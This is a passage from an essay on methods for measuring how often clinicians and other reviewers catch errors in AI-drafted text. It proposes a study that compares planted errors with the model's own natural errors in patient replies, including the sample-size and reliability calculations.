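
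Zhou and colleagues could count errors so thoroughly because the correct text of a dictated note is whatever the doctor said. An AI scribe's note has no single correct text to check against, because the scribe has to choose what to include and how to phrase it. The dictation audit also couldn't detect a doctor's own mistakes, such as a wrong dose that the software transcribed accurately.

Comparing these results with the ones from seeded errors is not worth much, because the people, sources, errors and time available all differed. The primary care physicians who edited AI replies to patients dealt with about a third of the planted faults. Among the natural errors, the emergency physicians removed the invented splint five times out of six, but only one editor in 13 corrected the angle in the paper-folding video. The splint result might suggest that natural errors are easier to catch than seeded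 ones, and the video result that they are much harder.

A fair comparison needs the same people to review both seeded and natural errors. Dong and colleagues' experiment on teaching videos did not compare the two. OpenAI's study of CriticGPT came closer, because contractors reviewed both inserted bugs and bugs ChatGPT had written, but its sample of natural bugs has the selection problem.

### A study of both kinds of error

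A study could settle this question by giving each reviewer both seeded and natural errors and checking whether the reviewers who catch more of one kind also catch more of the other. AI-drafted replies to patients would suit such a study well because they are short and the Stanford taxonomy provides a list of error types.

The researchers would first need a good list of natural errors. Two clinicians, working separately, could each use the patient's message and record to work out what a correct reply must contain, then compare the AI draft with their own version. *Right or Wrong?* (2016), a post about checking the numbers in statistical reports, recommends a similar approach, in which two programmers write critical parts of an analysis independently and compare the results. An AI checker could also suggest errors, since it may miss different ones than the clinicians do. A third clinician would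 confirm each suspected error against the record.

These clinicians should be much more thorough than the participants. In the example with 100 errors, suppose each clinician finds 95 per cent of the easy errors and 60 per cent of the hard ones. Their combined list will contain about 92 errors, and an ordinary reviewer will catch 53 per cent of those, close to the true rate of 50 per cent. Using more thorough clinicians therefore reduces the selection problem much more than adding a second ordinary reviewer.

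For each natural error, the researchers would plant a matching one in another draft by the same model. The two should be of the same type and severity, and a reviewer should need the same source to catch them. For example, if the natural error is an out-of-date dose that only the medication list reveals, the seeded error should be another plausible dose that only the medication list reveals. The researchers shouldn't match errors by how often people catch them in a trial run, because that would force the catch rates to agree.

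Suppose the researchers assemble 120 such pairs and recruit 120 clinicians. Each clinician edits 96 replies: 24 with a natural error, 24 with a seeded error and 48 with no known error. No one sees both members of a pair. The researchers correct any other natural errors they know about, so that every faulty reply contains one known error. At three minutes per reply, each clinician works for nearly five hours, and the whole group works for 576 hours.

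The researchers would compare the catch rates for seeded and natural errors by subtracting one from the other. If the catch rates for individual errors have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points. That is precise enough to tell whether natural errors are caught half as often as seeded ones, but not to rule out a small difference.

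Comparing the ranking of reviewers is harder, because 24 errors give only a rough idea of how good someone is. If the correlation between one person's results on different errors is 0.1, a score based on 24 errors has a reliability of

(24 × 0.1) ÷ (1 + 23 × 0.1) ≈ 0.73.

Even if skill at catching seeded errors correlated perfectly with skill at catching natural ones, the two sets of scores would then correlate at only about 0.73. A true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.58. The researchers should therefore report both the raw correlation and an estimate corrected for reliability. With 120 clinicians, the corrected estimate would have a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0.6 to 0.95. With 60 clinicians and 12 errors of each kind, the interval would run from about 0.4 to 1, which is too wide to be much use.

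A clinician who flags almost everything will catch many seeded and natural errors, so the two catch rates could be correlated even if they don't reflect a shared skill. The researchers could use the 48 replies with no known error to identify such clinicians. They could then compare how well each clinician distinguishes faulty replies from sound ones, and check whether the correlation remains.

To test whether seeds rank tools correctly, the researchers could give half the clinicians one editing interface and half another. The margin of error on the difference between interfaces would be about 7 points for each kind of error, or more if an interface helps with some errors much more than others. This would be only one comparison, so the researchers would have to repeat the study with other interfaces before relying on seeds to choose between tools in general.

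If clinicians caught natural errors at, say, 60 per cent of the rate at which they caught the matched seeds, a hospital could put *k* = 0.6 into Mills's formula and get a better estimate. But that figure would apply only to that model, those replies and those clinicians. A newer model might make fewer obvious mistakes and leave mainly subtle ones, so the hospital would need to measure *k* again after changing models.
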